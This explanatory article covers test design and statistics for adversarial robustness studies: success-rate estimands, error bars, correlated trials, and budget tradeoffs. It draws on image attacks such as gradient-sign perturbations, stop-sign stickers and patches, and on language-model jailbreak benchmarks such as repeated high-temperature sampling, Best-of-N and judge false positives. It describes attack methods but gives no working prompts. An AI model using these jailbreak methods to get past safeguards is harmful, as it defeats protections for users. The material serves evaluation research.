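# How many attacks per sample? Test scale, statistical power and compute limits in adversarial robustness studies

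## What a robustness test counts: samples, attack configurations and trials

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The altered input is an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it is an adversarial attack. Researchers measure robustness by running one or more attacks on each input in a set and counting the failures. Random testing is a poor substitute because it can easily miss rare failures that an adversary would deliberately search for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A test on a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of catching that failure.

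### Attacks and their configurations

An attack can be too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which on the network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption under the same picture in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The rule for choosing the direction of each change fits on one line:

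x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the error grows, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, so many pixels together produce a large shift even though none moves by more than ε.

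Other attacks alter the physical object that the camera sees. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern of black and white stickers, printed it, put it on a real stop sign and photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They wanted a road-sign classifier to output "Speed Limit 45". Stickers that resembled graffiti succeeded in 10 of the 15 photographs, and a more abstract design succeeded in all 15. The abstract design also worked in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot from an approaching car. Four of the five graffiti failures came at a distance of 5 feet. In one of these the classifier output "Yield", so counting any wrong label as a success would have given 11 successes instead of 10.

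A sample is one independent test item, such as an image, a scene, a robot task or a prompt. An attack configuration is one setting of everything that varies in the attack. A trial is one test of one sample under one configuration, with one recorded outcome. The graffiti test had one sample (the sign) and 15 configurations, and therefore 15 trials.

A configuration includes the attack method and its internal settings, such as the step size, the number of iterations and the search's random starting point. It also includes the strength of the attack (ε, or the size of a patch) and, in a physical or rendered scene, the patch's position, the viewpoint, the lighting and the weather. The attacker chooses some of these, and the rest depend on the surroundings. Carlini and colleagues warn that internal settings can change success rates by orders of magnitude. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues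 built a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in street photographs, with software that draws a patch onto each sign in the right perspective and light. When they left out the lighting adjustment, the patches' success rate rose by 23 percentage points against one detector and 14 against another.

### Several rates from one table

Suppose a study takes four images of road signs that the model classifies correctly. It draws a patch on the upper or lower half of each sign in three sizes, which gives six attack configurations per image. This is a full factorial design because it tests every combination of position and size. The outcomes below are invented; 1 marks a successful attack and 0 a failed one.

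| Image | Upper, small | Upper, medium | Upper, large | Lower, small | Lower, medium | Lower, large | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Successes | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 24 |

The attack success rate (ASR) over trials is 8/24, or 33%. The any-success rate, the share of samples on which at least one configuration succeeded, is 3/4, or 75%. The success rates of individual configurations range from 0% to 50%. A paper could report any of these figures as "the attack success rate" and be arithmetically correct.

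Adding configurations can raise the any-success rate or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, whereas the ASR over trials can rise or fall. Had the study run only the first configuration, its any-success rate would have been 25%. With the three upper positions it would have been 50%, and with all six it is 75%.

The most successful single configuration in the table fails on two images, whereas all six together fail on only one, because a configuration that fails on image C succeeds on image B. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to find the worst outcome for each example before averaging. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) run four attacks on each example and record a success if any of them works. On one classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes,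 accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the individual attacks and 18.5% under all four combined. The third attack achieved nothing, since the model's accuracy was also 79.3% with no attack. This is an extreme case. For most of the models they tested, the best single attack came within a tenth of a percentage point of the combined figure.

### Clean errors and robust accuracy

The model classified all four images in the table correctly before the attack, and most studies compute ASR over such samples only. Eykholt and colleagues count a success only if the model correctly classified the clean sign from the same distance and angle, so that they don't attribute errors caused by the viewpoint to the sticker. In a simplified version of Hingun and colleagues' benchmark, the Faster R-CNN detector missed 20.2% of signs without a patch and 50.5% of signs with a small one. The ASR, computed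 over the signs that the detector had found before the patch was added, was 39.2%. The 50.5% overstates the patch's effect because it includes signs that the detector misses even without a patch. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers instead accept any change of label, whether or not the first label was right.

Robust accuracy has a different denominator. It is the share of all samples that the model classifies correctly both before the attack and under every attack tried. Add to the table a fifth image, E, which the model gets wrong with no patch on it. The any-success rate stays at 3 out of 4, because E does not enter it. Clean accuracy (accuracy without any attack) is 4/5, and robust accuracy is 1/5, since only image A survives everything. In general,

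robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − any-success rate),

which here gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

The two measures can rank models differently. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, one CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.20% and a robust accuracy of 44.83%, while another had 80.89% and 43.48%. The first model is better by robust accuracy, but the formula gives it an any-success rate of 48.6%, which is worse than the second model's 46.2%. Readers need the clean accuracy to convert one measure into the other.

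### Error bars, power and correlated trials

All these rates are estimates, because the test images are a sample from a much larger population of images that the model might be given. A different sample would have produced different rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for this uncertainty in language-model evaluations, treating the questions as random draws from an unseen population. The same formulas apply to attacks on images.

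When each outcome is either 0 or 1, the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). It gives the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. If an attack succeeds on 120 of 400 images, each attacked once, then p is 0.30 and the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 25.5% to 34.5%. If researchers repeated the study many times with fresh images, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The approximation works when n is reasonably large and the rate is not too near 0 or 1. For 15 successes in 15 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate could be below 1.

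Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 30% against one model and 40% against another, and a study tests the attack on 400 images per model, with a separate set for each. The standard error of the difference is √(0.21/400 + 0.24/400), or 3.4 points. If a difference counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the study's power is about 85%. With 100 images per model, the standard error doubles and the power falls to about 32%, so the study would miss the ten-point difference about two times out of three.

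Running both models on the same items usually reduces the number of items needed to detect a difference, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. In Miller's worked example of such a paired comparison, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 questions. The example assumes finely graded scores with no noise in individual answers. Most attack studies instead record single yes-or-no outcomes, for which Miller's formula and variance figures give about 3,900 questions.

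Unlike the trials discussed so far, those in the table are not independent, because the outcome of one trial on an image helps predict the outcomes of others on the same image. After the patch had failed on image A five times, we would expect the sixth attempt to fail too, and success on image D is nearly as predictable. Treating the 24 trials as independent gives a standard error of √(0.333 × 0.667/24), or 9.6 points. Treating each image as one observation gives four success rates (0%, 17%, 33% and 83%) with a standard deviation of 36 points, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 18 points. Four images are far too few to trust either figure, but the second calculation at least accounts for the dependence between trials on the same image. Its variance is 3.5 times the first one's, a ratio statisticians call the design effect.

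The size of the correction depends on the data. Miller compared the two calculations on reading-comprehension tests that ask several questions about each passage. Compared with the naive calculation, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H. Researchers often seem to neglect the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. To estimate the error, the paper resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. The equivalent in an attack study is to resample whole images, each with all its configurations. Sometimes the samples themselves are related. The 14,651 signs in the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues come from 8,433 photographs, and signs in the same photograph share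 a camera and the weather.

### Ten thousand trials, two designs

A paper that reports 10,000 trials may describe a single-configuration test, with one attack on each of 10,000 samples, or a dense sweep, with 100 attacks on each of 100 samples.

If the success rate is 30%, the standard error in the single-configuration test is 0.46 points. The sweep's standard error is about the same if trials on one sample are independent. It is ten times as large, 4.6 points, if all hundred trials on a sample always have the same outcome. The sweep also covers fewer kinds of image. If 1% of images have a feature that makes them fragile, a random draw of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a draw of 10,000 will contain about a hundred.

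In return, the sweep gives information about each sample that a single-configuration test cannot. An image that survived its only trial might have failed under the next viewpoint or random start. A researcher therefore needs many samples to estimate how often a given attack succeeds on images of a certain kind, but many configurations to learn from which angles a patch works or whether an attacker with a hundred attempts would get through.

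Published studies range from tests of many objects, each in one condition, to tests of a single object under varied conditions. Hingun and colleagues attack thousands of signs, each in the one pose and light the camera captured. They argue that physical tests on a few objects seldom allow statistical conclusions. They are right about road signs in general, but the 15 photographs by Eykholt and colleagues are still decent evidence about one stop sign, including that the graffiti stickers mostly failed at close range.

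## Choosing what to report: average success, worst case or range of conditions

The 24 invented trials on road signs gave a success rate of 33% over trials, 50% for the best single configuration and 75% for any configuration. Each figure measures something different, so researchers need to decide which one they want before they run the trials. Statisticians call the quantity a researcher wants to know the estimand, and the number computed from the data the estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this distinction to jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. They argue that a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful when their estimands are comparable and each rate measures its own estimand accurately. If the estimands differ, a larger study makes the estimates more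 precise but doesn't make them comparable.

### Three estimands and the threats they fit

Average success is the probability that the attack works on a random sample under a random configuration. It suits conditions set by chance, such as the weather or a car's position when its camera records a frame. The distribution of configurations is part of the definition. The 33% in the road-sign table is the average if all six combinations of position and size are equally common. If four in five patches were small, with the rest split evenly between medium and large, the same 24 outcomes would give an average of 19%.

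Any-success is the probability that at least one of the configurations tried works on a random sample. It suits an attacker who can choose a configuration for each sample and find out which one works, for instance by querying the model. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, measures this kind of per-sample worst case. A report needs to list the configurations tried next to the any-success figure, because adding configurations can raise the figure but never lower it.

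An attacker who can choose only once, such as someone printing a single sticker design for every stop sign in a city, needs the configuration with the highest average success. That configuration reached 50% in the table, and this attacker cannot get the 75%. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish these two estimands and note that published papers have called both "Top-1". They also distinguish between choosing the best configuration on the test samples themselves and choosing it on separate data. The first method can overstate the chosen configuration's success rate, because part of its lead may be due to luck on those particular samples.

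The third estimand is the range of conditions, such as distances and angles, in which a fixed attack works. It suits a patch that the attacker cannot change once it is on the wall and that cameras record from many views. AdvScene calls this range the attack's operational envelope (see the section on physically realistic testing). For the graffiti stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the average success rate is less informative than the fact that most of the failures came at 5 feet. A driver's camera passes through the longer distances first, so an attack that works from 40 feet down to 10 may do its damage before it stops working.

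### How any-success grows with the number of trials

Suppose that each trial on a sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One trial fails with probability 1 − p, and all K trials fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

any-success = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) consider an attack that succeeds with probability 0.01 on each independent trial. The chance of at least one success is 1% after one trial, about 50% after 69 and about 60% after 90, although the attack is no better on any single trial.

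In practice p differs from sample to sample, which greatly changes the curve. The three populations below all have an average p of 0.10.

| Population of samples | 1 trial | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample has p = 0.10 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Half have p = 0.19, half have p = 0.01 | 10% | 49% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| One in ten has p = 1, the rest p = 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

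For a given average success rate per trial, any-success (the share of samples broken at least once in K trials) rises fastest when all samples are equally vulnerable. Variation slows the rise because extra vulnerability adds little for samples that would break within a few trials anyway, while the less vulnerable samples take many trials to break. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This function is concave in p, so its average over unequal values of p is lower than its value at their average.

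Variation between samples also makes trials on the same sample correlated, since a success suggests that the sample is an easy one. For two trials with success probability p and intra-sample correlation ρ,

any-success = 1 − (1 − p)² − ρ·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.3, this gives 51% for unrelated trials, 40.5% for ρ = 0.5 and 30% for ρ = 1, where the second trial adds nothing. ρ is 0.09 in the middle row of the table. Similar configurations add further correlation, since a patch that fails at one position will probably also fail two pixels to the left.

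The formula is therefore a poor guide when a study has already recorded many trials per sample. If M recorded trials on a sample include k successes, the chance that a random selection of n of them contains at least one success is exactly 1 − C(M − k, n)/C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For three of the six configurations in the road-sign table, this gives 0%, 50%, 80% and 100% for images A to D, or 57.5% on average. The three upper positions alone gave 50%, but the calculation averages over every choice of three, so its result doesn't depend on which three were tested first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this kind of estimate for jailbreaks and warns that it describes an attacker's n attempts only if the recorded trials are genuinely different. To check this, it suggests dividing the number of distinct responses per request by the number of trials.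 A value near 1 means there are few or no exact repeats, though the check can miss near-duplicates.

Some attackers need every attempt to succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if all k attempts work, so the expected success rate across samples is E[p^k]. Variation between samples helps the attacker on this measure. After ten trials, the bottom population in the table still scores 10%, while the other two score almost zero. A patch that has to fool a camera in frame after frame is closer to this case than to any-success.

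### 392 trials against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two success rates in a well-known comparison of attacks estimated different quantities. Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation in 2023, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that uses gradients to find a string of characters to append to the request.

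Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and a second model, the judge, decided whether it counted as a success. GCG improved its string over 500 steps and then sampled a single response. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is thus close to an any-success rate over 392 trials, while GCG's 0.31 is the success rate of one trial. A request with only a 1% chance of success per trial would succeed at least once in 392 independent trials with probability 0.98. Both numbers may be accurate, but they don't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps had worked.

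To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests and 49 settings, drawing 49 responses for every combination, or 240,100 per model. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where the model's choice of words is most random. But the any-success rate over 49 responses rose steadily as the settings became more random.

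The rates for individual requests explain the difference. At low temperature, most requests either almost always succeeded or almost always failed. Higher temperature made many of the successful requests less reliable and raised others from a near-zero chance of success to a small one. The average hardly changed, but a small chance per trial is enough to produce at least one success in 49 trials. This resembles moving from the bottom row of the table above towards the top. On the smaller 7B model, the single-response rate rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings themselves had some effect there.

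These results also cast doubt on the baselines in jailbreak studies. In a large evaluation, Chu and colleagues gave 17 attack methods about 50 trials per request but tried the unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0 and drew 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier evaluation, the best method scored 0.88 on that model and most scored below 0.6. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges, but a score of 0.6 after 50 trials does not show that a method works better than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

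Changing the budget can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, scored 32% with one response, while a rewriting attack with five separate searches and up to 25 responses scored 64%. When they allowed DeepInception five responses and cut the rewriting attack to one search with at most five, the scores became 66% and 16%. This changed the structure of the search as well as the number of trials, and the test covered only 50 requests without repeated runs. Still, the gap between the attacks shifted by 82 points, which is far too much for anyone to quote either comparison without its budget.

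### Predicting success at larger budgets

Attackers can often run more trials than researchers can, which gives researchers a reason to measure any-success for a small number of trials N and extrapolate the curve. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) started this line of work with an attack that randomly changes a request, for example by altering its capitalization, until one version succeeds. Its analysis found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request, which suggests that successes come largely from chance. The paper fits the curve −log(ASR) ≈ a·N^(−b), where ASR is the any-success rate after N trials, so −log(ASR) falls towards zero as a power of N.

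Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar law from the variation between samples. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

any-success ≈ 1 − C·N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β),

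where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The exponent α describes how many samples have a p close to zero. A small α means that there are many of them and that the surviving samples disappear slowly. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

Researchers don't need to estimate the constant C if they have measured the share of samples that survive n trials. Multiplying that share by (n/N)^α gives the share that survive N trials. For example, if 40% of samples survive 100 trials and α is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000 trials, for an any-success rate of about 84%. Assuming the same p for every sample would instead predict that almost none survive.

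A naive forecast, which uses each sample's observed rate, instead underestimates success over many trials. A sample with no success in 100 trials gets an estimated p of zero, so it is counted as safe for any number of trials, even if its true p is 0.002. Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. When predicting the result of 1,000 trials from 100, the naive forecast was off by 12.04 percentage points on average and their beta forecast by 1.66. For random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the actual success rate was 92.6%, the naive forecast 77.2% and the beta forecast 89.4%. The beta forecast's largest error was about 6 points. Their data also contain another reversed ranking, in which letter changes did worse than a trained attack called ADV-LLM on a single trial against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken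 it by 15 trials.

Researchers disagree about how far such a curve extends. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the power law gives way to an exponential one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and attributes the exponential part to the limited size of the datasets. The second explanation is plausible because any finite set of requests has a hardest one, and if its p is above zero, the share of requests that survive every attempt must eventually fall exponentially, whatever the wider population looks like. Some evidence supports a tenfold extrapolation for these models and attacks, but a study cannot derive a figure for a million trials from a hundred.

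### Scoring errors accumulate as well

The any-success formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, one trial produces a false success on 1% of the samples that the attack never beats. Over 392 independent trials, this rises to 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. Keeping it below 5% would require a false-positive rate below about 1 in 7,600. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar responses, so the errors are seldom independent and false successes accumulate more slowly, but they can still make up most of the reported successes.

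Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three automatic judges recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases recorded a success on every request, a trained classifier on 80%, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions on 50%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent texts that contained words from the request. One author's informal reading of the responses put the share at about 42%. By that estimate, repetition had uncovered some real failures, but more than half of the successes recorded by the refusal-phrase judge were false.

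Errors that differ between models can create a difference in safety where none exists. For a single trial, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose two models both have a true p of 0.001 on every request, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes. Its false-positive rate is 0.1% on the first model's responses and 1% on the second's, perhaps because the second model refuses in an unusual style. After 100 independent trials the true any-success rate is 9.5% for both. The study would report 17% for the first model and 67% for the second.

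A person can often correct this with modest effort. Any-success requires only one real success per sample, so the reviewer can skip the recorded failures and check each sample's recorded successes until one is confirmed.

An image classifier's label usually needs no judge, but image studies have a similar problem with errors that the attack did not cause. If a classifier misreads a clean road sign in 2% of views, and the errors are independent, 87% of signs will be misread in at least one of 100 views with no patch. Eykholt and colleagues guarded against this by checking the clean sign. A study with randomness can run a no-attack control with the same number of trials per sample as the attack, as the resampling baseline does for language models.

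### PatchMap: one patch in thousands of positions

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) provides data on average success, worst case and range of conditions for the same attack. Its benchmark, PatchMap, pastes ready-made patches onto photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection in 1,000 classes. The patches are placed at every second pixel in both directions, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions on an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The target is ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the success rates cover only images that it classifies correctly without a patch.

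The preprint of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes 50,000 images, ten patches and three sizes, which makes about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ possible placements, but it reports 1.1 × 10⁸ runs. A table in the journal version lists the tests run as 2,000 images, two patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions, or 150,528,000 placements. Elsewhere, the journal version still repeats the preprint's counts.

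The results for the patch called "Plate" differ widely by estimand.

| Patch size | Random position | Any grid position |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 pixels (about 5% of the image) | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 25 × 25 pixels (about 1.25%) | 0.19 | 0.79 |

Halving the side of the patch halves its success rate at a random position but lowers the any-position rate by only five points. A defender would therefore conclude that size matters a lot if the concern is stickers that land at random, but hardly at all if the concern is an attacker who can test every position.

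The figures also show how strongly the positions are correlated. If trials were independent, with a success rate of 0.39, fewer than four positions would be enough to reach 0.84, and twenty would succeed on practically every image. For the smaller patch, about seven independent trials would match the success rate of the whole grid. Kimhi and colleagues found in a preliminary test that using every pixel instead of every second one, which quadruples the number of trials, left the results unchanged. They attribute this to the first layer of ResNet-50, which moves in steps of two pixels.

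The 0.84 needs some caution because it may come from the preliminary test, which covered only 50 random images. That test's any-position rates for the two chosen patches, 0.84 and 0.94, are identical to those in the main results for the 50-pixel size. This may be a coincidence, but if the main table reuses the preliminary values, the 95% interval around 0.84 extends at least ten points to either side, though it would still not come close to 0.39.

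An attacker also has to find the vulnerable position. Kimhi and colleagues tried to do this without querying the target model, by using a separate model to locate the object in the picture and placing the patch where it covers as much of the object as possible. This raised the success of the 50-pixel "Plate" on ResNet-50 from 0.39 to 0.46, still well below the any-position rate of 0.84. (The abstract claims gains of 8 to 13 points over random or fixed placement, but for this patch the journal's table shows gains of 3 to 7 points over random placement, depending on the model.) The any-position rate therefore applies to an attacker with access to the model or to a good copy of it. Without such access, a realistic success rate is much closer to the average.

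PatchMap summarizes the range of conditions in two ways. A heat map gives the success rate at each position across all images, which shows where a patch tends to work. The quantile measure, ASR_q, is the share of images that the patch fools at more than a fraction q of the positions. At q = 0 it equals the any-position rate. At q = 0.5 it counts only images that the patch fools at more than half of the positions, so it describes attacks that need little precision in placement. In the road-sign table, where the six configurations take the place of positions, ASR_q is 75% at q = 0, 50% at q = 0.25 and 25% at q = 0.5.

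The area under the curve of ASR_q from q = 0 to q = 1 equals the average success rate, 33% in the road-sign example, and the left end of the curve gives the any-success rate. The curve also shows how failures are distributed across samples. In PatchMap, the 50-pixel "Guitar" patch fools the model on more images than "Plate" for q up to about 0.4, where the curves cross, and "Plate" fools it on more images beyond that. "Guitar" has the higher any-position rate (0.94 against 0.84) but the lower success rate at a random position (0.32 against 0.39). A paper that reported only one of these rates could name either patch as the stronger attack, depending on which rate it chose.

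### Does worst-case success indicate ordinary risk?

Safety engineers sometimes use attacks to judge how a model will cope with ordinary disturbances, reasoning that a model that survives the worst case will survive anything milder. This holds if no configuration in a set succeeds, because the average success rate over that set is then zero under any distribution. But attacks usually succeed against models without special training, and the average can then lie anywhere from near zero up to the any-success rate, so the worst case is not enough to judge how the model will cope with ordinary disturbances.

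*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compares adversarial attacks with random noise on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Rossolini first ran an attack on each image and recorded the direction of the pixel changes. He then added random noise of the same size, tilted towards that direction by an amount set by a parameter κ, and counted how often the model failed over 256 draws. At κ = 0 the noise is purely random, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. The reference value of κ is the fourth root of the number of pixel values, about 19 for these images. At that value the noise still points almost entirely in random directions, and its average cosine with the attack is about 0.05.

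The table shows results for ResNet-50 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. FGSM is the one-step gradient rule of Goodfellow and colleagues, and PGD-20 takes 20 smaller gradient steps. Rossolini's own directional noisy attack searches for directions in which nearby noise also causes errors.

| Attack | Success rate of the attack | Failure rate under slightly tilted noise |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 1.000 | 0.031 |
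| FGSM | 0.909 | 0.144 |
| Directional noisy attack | 0.995 | 0.178 |

PGD-20 fools the model on every image, but when noise is sampled around the directions it finds, the model fails on only 3% of draws. Failures are almost five times as common around the directions found by FGSM, a weaker attack. A stronger optimiser evidently finds narrower regions of failure, so improving the attack can make its direction a worse guide to ordinary risk.

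Attack success also hides differences between models. PGD-20 succeeds on at least 99.9% of images for all four models that Rossolini tested at this strength. Under noise tilted towards the directional attack, their failure rates range from 0.082 for the vision transformer ViT-B to 0.234 for VGG-16. The PGD-20 column would not help someone choose between these models for a camera with a noisy sensor.

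Rossolini also searched with random noise and counted an image as a failure if any draw caused an error. Even with up to 700,000 draws per image, far fewer images failed than under the attacks, except when the permitted change was large. Running more random trials therefore isn't enough to turn an average-case test into a worst-case one, because gradient attacks reach failures that random sampling would almost never find.

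His experiments use independent noise in each pixel, which is a narrow representation of ordinary conditions. Rain, glare and a change of viewpoint alter many pixels together, and a model may be far more sensitive to these changes than to noise. The results don't show that a patch which works in the worst position is harmless in an average one, and PatchMap's 0.39 suggests that it isn't. A researcher who wants to know the risk under ordinary conditions has to draw configurations from a distribution that resembles those conditions and report the average.

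## Choosing between more samples and more configurations per sample

For a limited number of trials, testing more samples usually gives a more precise average success rate than testing more configurations per sample. The gain in precision depends on the intra-sample correlation ρ, the degree to which trials on the same sample agree.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a study draws n samples at random and runs m trials on each, every trial under a freshly drawn configuration. A single outcome has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. Trials on different samples are independent, while two trials on the same sample have covariance ρσ². The sum of the m outcomes on one sample has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so their average has variance

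(1/m²)·[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Averaging over n independent samples divides this by n:

variance = (σ²/nm)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that nm independent trials would have, and the bracket is the design effect. Dividing nm by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally precise. For 10,000 trials, a 50% success rate and ρ = 0.3, the formula gives the following:

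| Samples × configurations | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 × 10 | 3.7 | about 2,700 | 1.0 points |
| 100 × 100 | 30.7 | about 326 | 2.8 points |

The variance also equals σ²·[ρ/n + (1 − ρ)/nm]. More configurations shrink only the second term, so the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, which is 333 for 100 samples. Ten configurations per sample would give an effective size of 270, and the other 9,000 trials in the bottom row add only 56.

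A ρ of 0.3 is realistic. Miller reports standard errors for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages, which gives it the same structure as a sweep of 250 samples and ten configurations. Accounting for the grouping by question raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. This is a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The same calculation for Miller's two reading-comprehension tests gives a ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. Attack studies rarely publish enough detail to calculate ρ this way.

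The formula assumes new configurations for every sample, but most sweeps run the same fixed set on all of them. If ten viewpoints represent every viewpoint a camera might have, the choice of those ten adds error. Suppose success rates vary between viewpoints with a standard deviation of 15 points. Ten randomly chosen viewpoints then add a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, which testing more images does not reduce. Drawing new viewpoints for each image avoids this problem but makes comparisons between particular viewpoints less precise.

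### How many configurations are worth their cost

A researcher should run one configuration per sample, as the table suggests, when an extra sample requires no work or compute beyond its trial. But a sample may require someone to model a scene, print a sticker or optimise a patch, and further trials on it may then take little extra work or compute.

Let a new sample cost a and each trial cost b, so that a study costs C = n(a + mb). Substituting n = C/(a + mb) into the variance gives

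variance = (σ²/C)·(a + mb)·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Multiplied out, the terms that depend on m are mbρ and a(1 − ρ)/m. The first grows with m and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives bρ = a(1 − ρ)/m², and therefore

m = √[(a/b)·(1 − ρ)/ρ].

With ρ = 0.3 and a = b, the best m is 1.5, so one or two configurations per sample are enough. If a sample costs as much as 100 trials, the best m is about 15. The next table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 10,000 trials allows in that case, again at a success rate of 50%.

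| Configurations per sample | Samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 95 | 3.4 points |
| 15 | 86 | 3.2 points |
| 40 | 71 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 50 | 3.9 points |

Any number of configurations per sample from 5 to 40 gives a result within a quarter of a point of the best, so a rough value of ρ is enough.

A small pilot study can supply one. Run m configurations on each pilot sample, and let B be the variance of the samples' success rates. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the samples, multiplied by m/(m − 1), where pᵢ is the success rate on sample i. B contains real differences between samples plus noise from the limited number of trials, and W/m estimates that noise. The estimate is therefore

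ρ ≈ (B − W/m)/(B − W/m + W).

For the four road signs in the invented table, B is 0.130 and W is 0.150, so ρ ≈ 0.41. With 50 samples and ten configurations each, an estimate of ρ near 0.3 has an error of about 0.06 by a standard approximation, which is precise enough for choosing m.

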